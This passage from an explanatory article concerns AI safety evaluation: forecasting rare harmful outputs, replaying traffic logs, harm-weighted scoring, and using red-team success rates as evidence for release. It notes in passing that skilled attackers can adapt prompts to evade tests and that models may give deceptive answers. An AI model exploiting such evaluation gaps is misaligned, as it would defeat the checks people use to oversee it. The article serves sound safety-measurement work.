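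A tenfold forecasting error may be tolerable when the alternative is a test that finds no failures. However, most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, and a model could give the same information in many other words. A smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku also produced accurate forecasts.

The rule behind the table in the previous section requires only a random sample. The method of Jones and colleagues also assumes that the most dangerous prompts follow their formula far beyond the tested range. They checked the formula for deployments up to about a thousand times as large as the test, but real systems receive billions of queries a day. Both methods assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts. If the test leaves out the 1% of traffic that contains the worst prompts, the forecast can be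 far too low even if the formula fits the rest well. Jones and colleagues say they didn't study such differences and note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a way to estimate, with fewer samples, how likely a given prompt is to produce a harmful answer. The method samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful answers more often, and weights each one by how likely the original model was to give it relative to the unsafe model. This resembles inverse-probability weighting, except that the evaluator can calculate each answer's chance of being sampled. Each estimate applies to only one prompt, so evaluators still have to choose which prompts to test.

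### What past traffic leaves out

Traffic logs record conversations with the previous model, so they underrepresent whatever people had learned not to ask it. The replayed conversations also contain the old model's replies, and users wrote their next messages in response to those. In OpenAI's study these problems mattered less than the faults in the replay, but all the models were closely related. Williams and colleagues don't claim that the method would still work for a much more capable model.

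OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT exclude business customers on its Enterprise plan, software that uses its models directly, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and people who don't allow their data to be used. These exclusions probably amount to much more than 1% of OpenAI's traffic. The rates observed after release come from the same filtered traffic, so comparing them with the forecasts can't show whether the model behaves worse in the excluded traffic.

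Traffic also changes after a release. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week with one model than between successive models. Changes to the instructions OpenAI gives its models may explain some of that weekly variation. Sampling the most recent conversations should help, but a new tool or a news event can still make last month's traffic unrepresentative.

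The most serious gap concerns determined attackers. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is a skilled attempt to make the model do something dangerous. A random sample of a million conversations will contain about ten such attempts. If none succeeds, the failure rate over all traffic is below 0.0003%, but up to 26% of skilled attempts could still succeed. Those ten attackers were also targeting the old model and would have tried something else against the new one.

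### When to count harm instead of failures

A failure rate gives every failure the same weight, so it is a poor basis for decisions about catastrophic risk. It is useful to a company that wants to know how often its customers will see a bad answer, or whether a new release gives deceptive answers more often than the last one.

Suppose that in a million conversations, Model A gives 100 insulting answers, while Model B gives ten insulting answers and one that helps someone seriously injure another person. Model B fails about a ninth as often, but if the injury counts as much as 1,000 insults, it does about ten times as much harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that 79% of benchmarks score answers only as pass or fail, ignoring severity, and it recommends multiplying the likelihood of each harm by its severity.

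Test results should be weighted by harm whenever a few rare failures could account for most of the damage. The severity figures are judgements, and people will disagree about whether an injury is as bad as 1,000 insults or a million. But using a plain failure rate is also a judgement, because it counts an injury and an insult as equally bad.

Weighting by harm also changes which conversations to test. Evaluators can oversample dangerous contexts and still recover the overall rate, as long as they know how much they oversampled each one. Williams and colleagues suggest this as a next step for their replays. This method works only for contexts that appear in the logs.

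Severity also affects how much evidence a release decision needs. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. To justify release, the test has to shift the odds towards safety by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%, that takes 915 independent prompts without a harmful answer. If both rates are 100 times lower, it takes about 92,000. For the rarest and worst harms, enlarging the prompt set soon becomes impractical.

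Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence with far fewer attempts. Suppose a red team would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it makes one full attempt and fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. In Kaur's calculation, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts if unsafe models failed on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. A team that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no such evidence, however high its success rate.

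The 90% and 10% are invented, and a real team would have to measure its own rates. To measure the first, it would have to attack a model already known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says that AI companies routinely build such models, but almost none publish how often their testers succeed against them.
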